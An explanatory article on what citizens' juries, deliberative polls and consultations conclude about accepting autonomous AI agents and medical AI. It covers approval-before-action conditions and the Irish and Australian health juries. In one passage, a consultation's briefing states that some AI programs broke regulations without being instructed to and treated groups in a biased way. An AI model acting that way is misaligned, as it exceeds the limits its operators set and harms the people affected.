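# What citizens' juries, deliberative polls and public consultations conclude about accepting autonomous AI

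## What are these processes, and what does accepting AI on conditions mean?

Citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are used to find out what ordinary people think about a public question after they have heard evidence and discussed it together. The group that meets is called a mini-public. It has from a dozen to several hundred members, and its make-up resembles that of a whole population. Organisers usually pick the members by sortition, a lottery balanced for age, sex, education and region. The government, company or institute that pays for the process is called the commissioning body. It sets the question and decides afterwards what to do with the answer.

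Since the late 2010s, several commissioning bodies have put questions about artificial intelligence to groups like these. Many of the questions concern autonomous AI, meaning systems that act or make decisions without a person deciding each one. Examples include software that rejects job applicants and AI agents, which plan and take actions such as payments on someone's behalf. Evidence about what the public will accept comes from mini-publics, structured consultations and ordinary opinion polls. Structured consultations collect informed views from people who do not have to meet. Poll respondents answer without preparation, so a poll percentage is not equivalent to a citizens' jury vote.

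### Where the methods came from

Two people independently invented the earliest modern methods. Peter Dienel, a sociologist at the University of Wuppertal in Germany, devised the planning cell, in which randomly selected residents study a local problem for a few days and write a report on it. The Wuppertal institute that continues the work still requires at least 25 people and three days, according to IDPF's *Planning Cell*. Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a dissertation on social ethics. The Jefferson Center, which Crosby founded in 1974 to refine the method, says the original aim was to bring more reason and empathy to citizens' discussions of policy and candidates.

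The two inventors made contact only in 1985. In his eulogy *Peter C. Dienel*, Crosby (2007) writes that Dienel was first, dating the first planning cell to 1971 and the first jury to 1974. The dates are not quite settled, since the Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Country report Germany* (2024) dates the first local planning cells, which Dienel ran in the district of Hagen-Haspe, to 1974.

James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the deliberative poll in a 1988 *Atlantic Monthly* article, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'*. The first one took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people spent a weekend discussing crime, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *The first Deliberative Polling®*. Terry Kirby reported in *The Independent*, which ran the event with Channel 4, that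 the share who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. There have since been more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

### One deliberative poll, step by step

Fishkin objected that ordinary polls pick up opinions people barely hold. A good poll gives everyone in the population an equal chance of selection. But as Fishkin and Luskin point out in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (2005), the typical respondent has hardly thought about the question before the interview and has little information to answer it with. The political scientist Philip Converse had called such answers "nonattitudes" in 1964. Fishkin's remedy was to keep the random sample but have respondents think about the question before answering.

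For example, in October 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with Fishkin's lab to run a forum on how AI chatbots should behave towards their users. They held it separately in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the American part in detail.

The polling firm YouGov recruited participants during the first survey, asking 4,082 Americans whether they would be interested in a series of online discussions. A third, 1,357, said yes. The organisers invited 968 of these and put the other 389 in a control group, who would only answer the surveys. In total, 393 people took part and 238 controls finished. The forum does not meet Fishkin and Luskin's standard of random sampling, because YouGov draws its panels from people who have signed up to answer surveys and then weights the results to match the population.

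Participants then received briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, that gave background on 38 policy proposals with arguments for and against. Over the weekend of 28 and 29 October, they discussed the proposals in small groups by video. In the design that Fishkin and Luskin describe, trained moderators encourage the shy and restrain the talkative, and organisers assign people to groups at random so that they meet others unlike themselves. The Meta forum was moderated by software, which managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened when somebody was uncivil.

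Each group also agreed on questions for panels of opposing experts, who answered them in plenary sessions. Participants usually ask what a policy would cost or lead to, rather than about plain facts, and a balanced panel will disagree about the answers.

Then the participants took the survey again. Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, describe a fuller version with three questionnaires, given at recruitment, on arrival and at the end. Comparing the second and last shows the effect of the weekend alone, while comparing the first and last also includes the effect of the reading and arguing that people do at home once they know they are going.

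The final step is to subtract whatever happened to the control group in the meantime:

effect of taking part = (participants' change) − (control group's change)

One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service even if that person is not informed. American participants' average rating of it fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The control group's rating also fell, although its members attended no sessions. After Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change, the drop was 0.595, about three-fifths of the raw figure. The accuracy of this adjustment depends on how well the two groups match, and organisers sometimes recruit more controls than participants to support the comparison. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants nationwide and 273 controls for an October 2025 poll on proposals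 in Colorado's AI law.

People can learn only so much in a weekend. In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought 319 Americans together online to discuss AI glasses and other wearables. The share who could pick the accurate description of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). An "informed" public therefore understands the options and trade-offs much better than it understands how the technology works.

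### Juries, assemblies, dialogues and consultations

A citizens' jury hears witnesses over several days and writes recommendations. A citizens' assembly works the same way but lasts much longer and usually has more people. Its members vote on the final text, and those who lose the vote often add a minority report. In a public dialogue, facilitators run workshops and report how participants reasoned and on what conditions they would agree to something, without a formal verdict. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, compared 289 cases for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The averages, from 2020, differ widely between methods. "Citizens' dialogue" is the OECD's nearest equivalent to a public dialogue.

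| Method | People | Days of meetings | From first to last meeting | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | Detailed collective recommendations |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | Collective recommendations |
| Planning cell | 24 | 3.2 | Under a week | A citizens' report |
| Citizens' dialogue | 148 | 2.1 | 4 weeks | Broad ideas and reactions |
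| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Under a week | Opinions before and after |

The name of a process doesn't reliably show which type it is. Česnulaitytė counts five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries because they were designed like juries. The OECD counted only processes that a public authority commissioned and that included at least a day of face-to-face discussion, so Meta's forums would not qualify on either criterion.

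The authority of these processes depends more on who commissions them than on the method used. In 2017 the South Korean government gave the 471 participants in a deliberative poll a mandate to decide whether work on two nuclear reactors should resume. They favoured resuming, and the government followed their decision. Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 could only make recommendations to parliament on abortion, and the government then called a referendum. Academics have run the great majority of deliberative polls as experiments, with no public authority behind them.

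Structured consultations have no standard size or length. In the simplest ones, researchers give people information about an issue before asking for their views. For example, the Program for Public Consultation (2025), a group at the University of Maryland, told people answering its questionnaire on AI that some AI programs had violated regulations without being instructed to, and that some had treated groups of people in a biased way.

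The "collective dialogues" in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) are among the more elaborate processes. Participants write answers online and vote on one another's, and software looks for statements endorsed by people who otherwise disagree. The language model GPT-4 turns these statements into draft policy clauses, which experts and the public revise before a final vote. Konya and colleagues regard this as deliberation at scale, but participants don't have to answer one another's objections face to face, as jurors do. Remesh, the company where Konya works, also hosts the Global Dialogues of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, and the organisers of a Stanford forum on AI agents planned to draw on them, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh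 In*.

An ordinary poll can do none of this, but each method has its own limitations. A deliberative poll estimates what a whole population would think after reflection, with enough participants to make comparisons. Those participants cannot rewrite the proposals, which is why Česnulaitytė considers the design very rigid. A jury can come up with a condition that no questionnaire writer had thought of, but its vote is a poor guide to national percentages, since one member in a group of 34 accounts for 3% of the vote. Dialogues are best for learning why people hold a view, and consultations for reaching people who would never give up a weekend to take part.

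### Four steps of autonomy

"Autonomous" covers too many arrangements to be much use in a question to the public. Four steps separate them, with household bills as the example:

1. **The system advises.** It points out that the electricity bill is due and looks too high. The person does the rest.
2. **The system proposes and waits for approval.** It prepares the payment and does nothing until the person agrees.
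3. **The system acts and reports.** It pays, then sends a notice that the person can check and contest.
4. **The system acts without review.** It pays, and nobody looks.

The same software can operate at any of the four steps, depending on the arrangements people make for its use. The largest change for the user comes between steps two and three, because at step three even an attentive person can no longer stop a mistake before it costs money.

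At the 2025 forum on wearables, participants rated three versions of AI glasses that roughly fit the ladder. After deliberation, 16.0% supported and 72.7% opposed glasses that constantly process the surroundings and decide on their own when to record (step four). Glasses that work out what to record but interrupt the wearer for permission (step two) had 46.0% support. Support was highest, at 85.5%, for glasses that record only at the wearer's direction, which barely fit on the ladder because the system takes no initiative. Participants rated each version separately, so one person could support several. The organisers did not ask about glasses that record first and report afterwards (step three).

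Some participants supported even step four for particular purposes. Some wanted glasses that could switch themselves on in an emergency, and some thought a disabled wearer should not have to keep granting permission for help interpreting their surroundings.

### Accepting on conditions

Conditional acceptance is the judgment that a use of AI is acceptable if stated safeguards are in place, and not otherwise. Someone who would welcome a refund guarantee but would use an AI agent without one has accepted it unconditionally.

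Suppose a woman would let an AI agent pay her bills if each payment is under $200, she is notified of it, and she can get the money back if the agent makes a mistake. If any of these safeguards is missing, she refuses. Three safeguards, each present or absent, make eight possible versions of the agent, and she accepts only the one with all three. On the ladder, she has agreed to step three, within a spending limit. If she had insisted on confirming every payment, a condition known as approval before action, she would have moved the agent down to step two. The refund doesn't change the agent's step, but it reduces what the agent's mistakes cost her.

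Suppose someone would let an AI agent pay her bills, but only within limits she sets. If a pollster asks whether she would let an agent pay her bills, yes or no, neither answer expresses her view. If she imagines an agent with her limits, she says yes and is counted with people who would hand over the whole account. If she imagines one without limits, she says no and is counted with people who would refuse any agent. The pollster cannot tell which agent she had in mind.

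The error can be very large across a population. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 accept the agent on any terms, 30 refuse it on any terms and 50 think as she does. The yes vote could be anywhere between 20 and 70 without anyone changing their mind. A pollster who asked about the agent both with and without the safeguards would get 70 yes votes with them and 20 without, and the difference would be the 50 people whose acceptance depends on the safeguards.

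The same subtraction works with Chang and colleagues' figures. After the 2023 forum, 34.0% of American participants favoured chatbots using past conversations without informing the user, while 78.0% favoured it if the user is informed and can see and delete the history. At least 44 in every 100 favoured the practice with those safeguards but not without them. Before any discussion, the gap was already about 24 points. Pollsters can therefore detect conditional acceptance if they word their questions well, but they need to know beforehand which conditions to ask about. The gap also widened with discussion, as the American participants moved significantly further than the control group on both proposals. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports a similar pattern in its forum on AI agents, where participants became more supportive of agents handling medical and financial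 tasks given safeguards such as approval before action.

People can endorse a rule for a product they don't want to own, so accepting AI on conditions does not imply enthusiasm for it. At the wearables forum, 85.5% of participants supported glasses that record on command, but only 35.8% thought AI glasses would improve their ability to do what they want in daily life. Conditional acceptance also doesn't depend on trust, if trust means being willing to rely on a system without checking it. The woman with the bills asks for notice and a refund because she does not trust the agent that far, and she might drop both conditions if she came to trust it.

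Actual use is a weak sign of acceptance too. By the end of the 2023 forum, 71.3% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something like it, while 54.4% thought AI had a positive impact. People try a system out of curiosity or because their employer installed it, and they may not use a system that they would readily let others use.

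## When will people let an AI agent act for them?

People are most willing to let an AI agent act for them when little is at stake. They will also consider it for medical and financial tasks, mainly if the agent has to stop and ask before the final step. Two deliberative polls and a structured consultation, held between October 2024 and November 2025 with about 2,400 participants, point to this pattern. The organisers' summaries contain few percentages, so the direction of opinion is clearer than its strength.

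### Routine tasks and risky ones

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the Industry-Wide Forum, a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in the project. Participants met online, and outside reviewers checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The reviewers came from the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a US digital rights nonprofit) and two Indian institutions, Ashoka University and the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur. Some also sat on the expert panels.

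Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for high-stakes medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalises an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports much the same views, along with support for using agents for repetitive tasks.

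Neither summary explains where participants drew the line between low and high risk. The subject of a task is only a rough guide to its risk. Paying a $15 phone bill is a financial task, but a mistake costs little and is easy to fix, whereas a mistake in booking travel could strand someone abroad. A rule requiring approval for every financial or medical action would apply to the phone bill but not to the travel booking.

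The public summaries also give no percentages for either country, from before or after the discussions. Meta's page refers readers to a full results report, and the lab's page offers a full briefing through Alice Siu, its associate director. Without the figures, readers cannot tell whether the people open to riskier uses were a large majority or a narrow one, or whether they changed their minds during the forum or arrived with that view. The lab writes that participants indicated this openness "in deliberation", which could refer to the group discussions rather than the final survey. Neither summary mentions a control group.

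Siu announced a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope, but no results from it have appeared. *Understanding AI Adoption*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 forum among its past projects.

The organisers' framing may also have affected the outcome. The forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, and both presuppose that people will use agents. The forum is therefore better evidence of the terms on which people would accept agents than of how many would rather do without them.

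People hold back in civic life as well as with money and health. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked about it, 30.6% of respondents were comfortable with AI generating their arguments and 26.6% with AI representing those arguments, but only 9.5% with AI attending meetings in their place. Financial risk cannot explain the drop, because no one's savings are at risk in a public meeting. People seem to mind being absent from some decisions even when their personal stakes are small.

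### What an agent may remember and when it should ask

A year before the Industry-Wide Forum, Meta and the Stanford lab held a forum on how agents should behave towards their users. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part. Another 1,033 people formed a control group. Chang and colleagues treat the event as five independent deliberations because the organisers recruited each country's sample separately.

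*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the lab's parent research centre at Stanford, summarises the full report by Chang and colleagues. Participants considered nineteen proposals with the help of background materials and a list of benefits and drawbacks. The treatment and control groups had similar demographics and attitudes to AI. Large majorities had used AI before, so the results are a weaker guide to people who had not.

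Several proposals dealt with memory. An agent that remembers that its user is vegetarian can order dinner without asking, but it may also remember things the user would prefer it to forget. Participants preferred proposals that let users make active choices about memory to those that turned it on by default or asked for permission only once. They also wanted reminders that the agent can personalise its service. One-time consent is weak because people usually give it when they sign up, before they have seen what the agent will remember or how it will use the information.

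The organisers disagree about how firmly participants' support for memory depended on safeguards. Meta writes that participants supported it "as long as" transparency and user controls are in place, which makes the safeguards a condition of support. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* uses "especially if" instead, which implies that people would support memory anyway and like it more with safeguards.

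The summaries do not give the percentages needed to settle this. Each description may fit some participants, as in the 2023 American forum, where about a third accepted chatbots using past conversations without notice and a larger group accepted it only with safeguards.

Participants in 2024 also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before generating output. Such questions make errors less likely, but unlike a request for approval, they don't let the user check an action before the agent takes it. For example, an agent buying a plane ticket could ask whether the user prefers a window seat and then buy the ticket without showing the price or the dates. If it had to show the complete booking and wait for a yes, the user could still prevent a mistake.

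Participants wanted agents to be transparent about the tasks they complete, and were less comfortable with agents acting autonomously when they could not see it happening. According to the lab, they favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, but CDDRL adds that they wanted users to know when an agent is responding this way. They also preferred that people learn about AI before using it.

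Some of these conditions protect people other than the user. Participants found it more acceptable for an agent to help with someone's real-life relationships if the other person knew about it. At the 2025 forum, participants consistently prioritized knowing when they are interacting with an agent. A restaurant employee who takes a booking from an agent never chose to use it, and benefits from disclosure but not from the customer's approval of the booking.

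This wish for control did not come from a general dislike of agents that take the initiative. After the discussions, fewer participants in the 2024 forum agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. CDDRL found no consistent difference between men's and women's ratings of the proposals.

### Permission over speed

The Collective Intelligence Project also asked about agents in the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, in the second half of 2025. This structured consultation reached more countries than the forums did, but its participants had much less preparation.

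The project finds participants through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. Participants join an online session on Remesh, where they write answers and vote on other people's. Each session lasts 30 minutes, according to Prolific's own account, *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025). Software translates the answers between seven languages. The published descriptions mention no briefing materials or experts to question.

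Prolific sets quotas by region. If 8.5% of the world's people live in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample should come from there. Where participants are hard to find, people from any country in the region can join, first come, first served. In reply to a reader's question about the sixth round, the Collective Intelligence Project called the result a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people from around 70 countries.

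That description is too generous. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, a methods paper from within the project, counts 1,037 participants from about 60 countries and describes the sampling as purposive, meaning that the organisers recruited people to fill categories and did not draw them at random. Hadfield also measures how closely each round matches the world's population:

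score = 1 − ½ × (sum, over all groups, of the gap between a group's share of the sample and its share of the population)

If a population is half women and a sample is 60% women, the shares of women and men are each off by 0.1. Half the sum of these gaps is 0.1, so the score is 0.9. The sixth round scored 0.995 for gender, 0.80 for continents and 0.59 for countries. It scored only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age, though the best possible sample of 1,000 would score 0.79. Combining country with urban or rural residence gave 0.41 out of a possible 0.95. Hadfield attributes the low scores on this measure to online surveys reaching too few rural people.

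Researchers can correct for such gaps by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, but then a few people have a large influence on the result. Hadfield calculates that weighting the sixth round's 1,037 answers by country, gender and age would make them about as precise as 202 answers from a simple random sample. For a result of 80%, the usual margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a random sample of 1,037. Even the larger margin is valid only if Prolific's participants think like other people of the same country, gender and age.

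The main result is strong enough to withstand these problems. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten respondents preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even when that makes them slower. The examples were handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. Suppose that four in ten people worldwide live in rural areas, and that the 80% figure holds only for the other six. For the overall share to fall to half, the rural share would have to be just 5%:

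0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50%

The project's claim that most people use AI daily is less reliable. The project reports daily use by 53% of urban participants and 38% of rural ones. With the same mix of urban and rural people, the overall figure would be 47%.

Among participants who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. This figure covers only frequent users, who may have seen more errors than most. Three-quarters considered automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI very important. Participants also wanted agents to explain their reasoning and make mistakes easy to undo. But hardly any of them had ever let AI handle their finances, so they were mostly describing how they expected to feel.

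The sixth round and the Industry-Wide Forum are only partly independent findings. The project developed the round in close partnership with the forum, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, and also helped to vet the forum's briefing materials. The same people therefore influenced how both groups encountered the choice between convenience and control. But the participants were different, and support for approval before action appeared both among people who had heard experts and among people who had spent a short session answering questions online.

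### Where countries differ

At the 2025 forum, participants in both the United States and India preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones. Participants in the five countries of the 2024 forum also favoured culturally or regionally tailored agents. The 2025 participants wanted an agent to learn about local norms by asking the user rather than by inferring them from the user's location or language. Such guesses would often be wrong, for example about a recent immigrant or someone who speaks English at work and another language at home.

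In the sixth Global Dialogues round, African and Middle Eastern respondents combined moderate trust in AI with a strong desire for human oversight, while North Americans were optimistic about innovation but sceptical about accountability. The project also reports that Asians trust AI companies more and governments less, while Europeans trust governments more and AI companies less. How much oversight people ask for, it reports, often depends on whether their society trusts institutions or technology more.

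The published numbers provide little support for this contrast. The project describes trust in AI companies in Asia as high, at 31.9%, but the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers seven rounds, puts global trust in them at about 34%. The two figures may come from different questions, but if they are comparable, Asia is slightly below the global average. A European figure would help, but the project's posts on agents don't include one.

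Small national and regional samples add to the uncertainty. Under Prolific's quotas, Southeast Asia would have contributed about 88 people to the sixth round. An evenly split answer from a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around 10 points. The 2024 forum averaged 177 participants per country, so chance could plausibly explain a difference of up to about 10 points between two countries. The public summaries include no differences larger than that in how countries rated the proposals, though the organisers may have found some.

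### Conditions before, during and after an action

The conditions apply at different moments and have different effects. In the table, a condition counts as affecting the ladder of autonomy if people accept a higher step with it than without it. At step two the agent waits for approval, at step three it acts and reports, and at step four it acts without review.

| When it applies | Condition | Where it came up | Effect on the ladder |
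|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The user chooses what the agent remembers | 2024 forum | None shown |
| Before | The user learns about AI first | 2024 forum | None shown |
| Before | The agent asks clarifying questions | 2024 forum | None shown |
| Before | The agent waits for approval | 2025 forum, Global Dialogues | Opens step two for medical and financial tasks |
| During | People know they are dealing with an agent | 2025 forum | None shown |
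| During | Users know when it responds to emotional cues | 2024 forum | None shown |
| During | The agent explains its reasoning | Global Dialogues | None shown |
| After | The agent reports what it has done | 2024 forum | Makes step three more comfortable than step four |
| After | Users can undo mistakes | Global Dialogues | Could open step three, but untested |
| After | A person steps in after an error | Global Dialogues | Could open step three, but untested |
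| After | Users get automatic refunds | Global Dialogues | Could open step three, but untested |

Requiring the user's approval before an agent acts has the clearest effect. Participants in the 2025 forum were cautious about medical and financial tasks but open to them with this safeguard. Meta describes them as more open to "agent autonomy" given safeguards such as final approval. However, an agent that needs final approval leaves the decision with the user, so it has reached only step two. The forum does not show that people would let an agent move money or change a prescription by itself, and companies should not cite it as if it did.

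Approval at the last step also doesn't cover much of what an agent does beforehand. Someone who approves a hotel booking may not know that the agent has already sent their passport number to three other hotels. This is a good reason to treat privacy safeguards as a separate condition, since they limit what the agent can do with personal data before the user has anything to approve.

The conditions that apply during an action are mostly about information. People want to know that an agent is involved and why it is doing what it does. None of the public summaries reports whether they also want to be able to stop it halfway. Being able to stop an agent hardly matters for a single payment, but it matters much more for a series of bookings that depend on one another, because the first two may be non-refundable by the time the user notices a problem with the third.

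Step three needs conditions that apply after the agent acts, since the user can no longer prevent the mistake. Participants in the 2024 forum were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously if this was not transparent to them, which suggests that they would prefer an agent that reports what it did to one that doesn't. This doesn't show that they would prefer it to an agent that waits for approval, and respondents in the sixth Global Dialogues round mostly preferred to be asked.

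Refunds, undo buttons and human help might change people's preference for approving each step. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people may be willing to embrace agents under "recoverable conditions", where they can correct what goes wrong. Its published results show that people want these protections as well as being asked for permission. Giving up permission would save users time and attention, but there is no evidence in the results that anyone would do so in return for the protections.

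Organisers could test this with a fairly simple survey describing the same payment agent in four versions: with approval only, with a guaranteed refund only, with both and with neither. If many people accepted the version with only a refund but rejected the one with neither, the refund would have moved the task to step three. People would also have to believe the guarantee. Most respondents in the sixth round held the companies that build AI primarily accountable for it, but in the project's 2025 index only about 34% trusted those companies, while 55% trusted AI chatbots.

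Payments probably suit such a move best, because a company can return the money. A refund would help much less with medical tasks, where a wrong dose may do permanent harm.

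## What do people require of AI in medicine?

Citizens' juries in Ireland and Australia both accepted AI in health care, but on different conditions. The Irish jurors wanted AI to work alongside people and never replace them. The Australian jurors wanted it to perform at least as well as current care, and did not ask for a clinician to check every result. These conditions conflict only when a system is more accurate alone than with a doctor.

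### The Irish jury

The Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry (IPPOSI) held a citizens' jury from September to December 2024 on whether Ireland should use more AI in health care. Saintraint (2025) describes the process in *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*. More than 500 people expressed interest and 371 sent in detailed applications. The organisers chose 24 of the applicants by lottery, using census data to balance gender, age, location, ethnicity and education. The jurors heard expert witnesses in six online sessions, then spent a weekend in Tallaght, near Dublin, drafting recommendations.

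The jurors voted on each draft with a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80% of jurors could live with it or better, which meant 20 people if all 24 voted. The rule measures tolerance more than enthusiasm, since a recommendation could pass even if nobody liked it. The jurors produced 19 recommendations over the weekend and settled six more by online vote in December.

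IPPOSI published the verdict in February 2025. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jurors said all 25 recommendations centred on a belief that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them". They also called for contingency plans in case AI systems fail, and for two new public bodies. A statutory regulator would set and enforce standards, including for licensing and monitoring, publish compliance reports and penalise breaches. A separate commissioner would handle complaints from the public, explain how the health service uses AI and look for ways to strengthen compliance. Separating the two roles helps because a regulator that licensed a system has some reason to defend it when a patient complains.

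*Citizens' jury calls for statutory regulator to oversee use of AI* (McCurry, 2025) reports that jurors backed early, low-risk use of "human-monitored" tools to relieve pressure on the health system. They also supported enrolling people's health data automatically for training AI, provided that people are clearly informed and can opt out. They said patients should have a right to know when AI is involved in their care and, where feasible, to choose diagnosis or treatment without it. The condition "where feasible" could weaken the right to choose considerably over time, because a hospital that no longer employs enough people to read scans can truthfully tell a patient that the alternative is not feasible.

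The reasons jurors gave publicly were mostly about accountability. Kim Lennard, a juror from County Meath, told reporters that a strong, independent regulator should make sure AI benefits patients and hold those who misuse it accountable. Another juror, Artur Banaszkiewicz, later joined a panel discussion that raised the risk of relying on AI too much, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). iheed, a medical education company that Banaszkiewicz advises, also says the process included a minority report. The news coverage left out that report, which made the jury look more united than it was.

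The word "alongside" leaves open how much a clinician has to do. In *Progressing oversight of AI* (Lynch, 2025), Richard Greene, chief clinical information officer of Ireland's public health service and a member of the jury's oversight panel, spoke of human oversight at each stage of care. He said clinicians want the final decision to stay with a clinician and the patient. This is step two on the ladder of autonomy, where the system proposes an action and waits for a person to decide. "Human-monitored" is a looser phrase. It would cover a hospital that lets a system report on routine X-rays and has a radiologist audit one in fifty, even though 49 of every 50 patients would get a result that no person had checked.

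### The Australian jury

In March and April 2023, researchers led by Stacy Carter of the University of Wollongong asked a citizens' jury under what circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports the result. A recruitment agency wrote to 6,000 randomly selected households, and 109 eligible people (1.8%) replied. The agency chose 30 of them by a lottery balanced for gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. It excluded clinicians and AI developers. The jury worked online for fifteen days and then met for three days in Sydney, where illness reduced it to 28 members.

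Four experts recorded short videos for the jurors on what AI is, how doctors screen for and diagnose disease now, and AI's possible benefits and harms. Each expert reviewed the others' drafts, and the jurors questioned all four online and in person. All four worked at universities or hospitals and co-authored the study, so no company that makes these systems supplied a main witness. The invitation letter had already warned that health workers tend to forget how to do tasks that AI takes over and can have trouble disagreeing with it when it is wrong, according to Carter, Aquino and Carolan (2024), in *Supplementary methods and results*.

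Thirteen of the jury's fifteen recommendations were unanimous. The jury wanted a national charter for AI in health care, run by an independent board whose chair has no ties to the health system or to investors. Developers would have to tell the regulator about a system's training data, flaws and limits. Health workers would train on a system before using it on patients, and bad outcomes and misuse would have to be reported. Patients could refuse AI or ask about alternatives. The jurors also declared access to AI in health care a universal right of Australians, which suggests that the public does more than tolerate it.

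Few jurors dissented. Two were uneasy about extending the right of access beyond citizens and residents, and one objected to making mixed training data mandatory because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better.

The jury said a system must perform at least as well as standard health care practice before Australia approves it, and must keep meeting that standard in use. None of the jury's fifteen recommendations requires a clinician to check each result. The text introducing the jurors' question explained that some systems can find disease without help from healthcare workers, so the jurors knew the issue could arise.

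The jurors' silence doesn't mean they consented, though. In their recommendations on training, they assumed that health workers would use the systems, so they may never have pictured a hospital where health workers don't. Carter and colleagues also write that the jury needed more time to word its recommendations, and that the lead facilitator chose to support general recommendations instead of ones limited to diagnosis and screening.

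The performance standard is also ambiguous. "Standard practice" could mean an average family doctor, a specialist or a whole hospital team, and a system might perform better than the family doctor but worse than the hospital team.

### Diagnosis with no clinician checking

No jury appears to have voted directly on whether AI should diagnose patients or sort them by urgency without a clinician checking. The closest deliberative evidence comes from dialogue groups that some of the same Australian researchers ran. *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues) found that participants supported AI that is well controlled, solves existing problems and gives patients more information about their health. They did not support AI that limits contact between patients and doctors or takes decision-making authority away from health professionals.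 This objection goes further than the Australian jury did, and the conclusion does not make it depend on how accurate the system is.

In Scottish breast screening, two people read each scan, and disagreements go to arbitration. *A stakeholder analysis to prepare for real-world evaluation* describes how people involved in the service responded to two possible changes. AI could replace one of the two readers, or it could sort the scans and influence which ones a radiologist sees. Most preferred replacing one reader, either because it looked easier to introduce or because a person would still be involved. Speaking from a patient's perspective, one worried that "a computer could stop my scan ever getting near a radiologist". The participants were stakeholders in a qualitative study, not members of a mini-public, but they were considering specific proposals.

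How a hospital divides work between AI and radiologists determines which mistakes a person can catch. If radiologists look only at the scans that AI flags as suspicious, they can correct false alarms, but they will never see a cancer that the AI missed. The hospital could describe this as AI with human oversight, even though no person would check the scans of the women the AI cleared.

Poll respondents make a similar distinction, though less sharply. In a UK survey, *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, half the respondents accepted AI-assisted imaging and 44.5% accepted AI-assisted triage. "Assisted" suggests that a clinician stays involved, so neither figure measures support for AI working alone.

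Shared CAIRE, a British research project, assessed AI tools that deal with patients outside the consultation room and leave a clinician to approve or veto the decision afterwards. If the patient has already acted on the advice by then, the clinician's review does not count as approval before action.

### Why keep a clinician in charge?

The case for keeping a clinician in charge has four premises:

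1. AI makes mistakes that a clinician would catch.
2. Someone must answer for the decision, and a clinician can.
3. A clinician knows things about the patient that the system doesn't.
4. Patients need contact with another person.

Therefore a clinician should make the final decision in every case. Neither jury set the argument out like this, but Carter and colleagues recorded all four worries among the Australian jurors' concerns: errors that harm patients, unclear lines of responsibility, AI's inability to put information together as people do, and the loss of human contact and empathy.

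The premises are easiest to assess when the system alone is more accurate than the doctor. One example is MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which uses several AI "doctors" to propose diagnoses, critique them and decide which tests are worth their cost. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to the Korean news article *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). General physicians correctly diagnosed 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On American emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The comparison did not include the specialists or teams who would normally handle the hardest cases.

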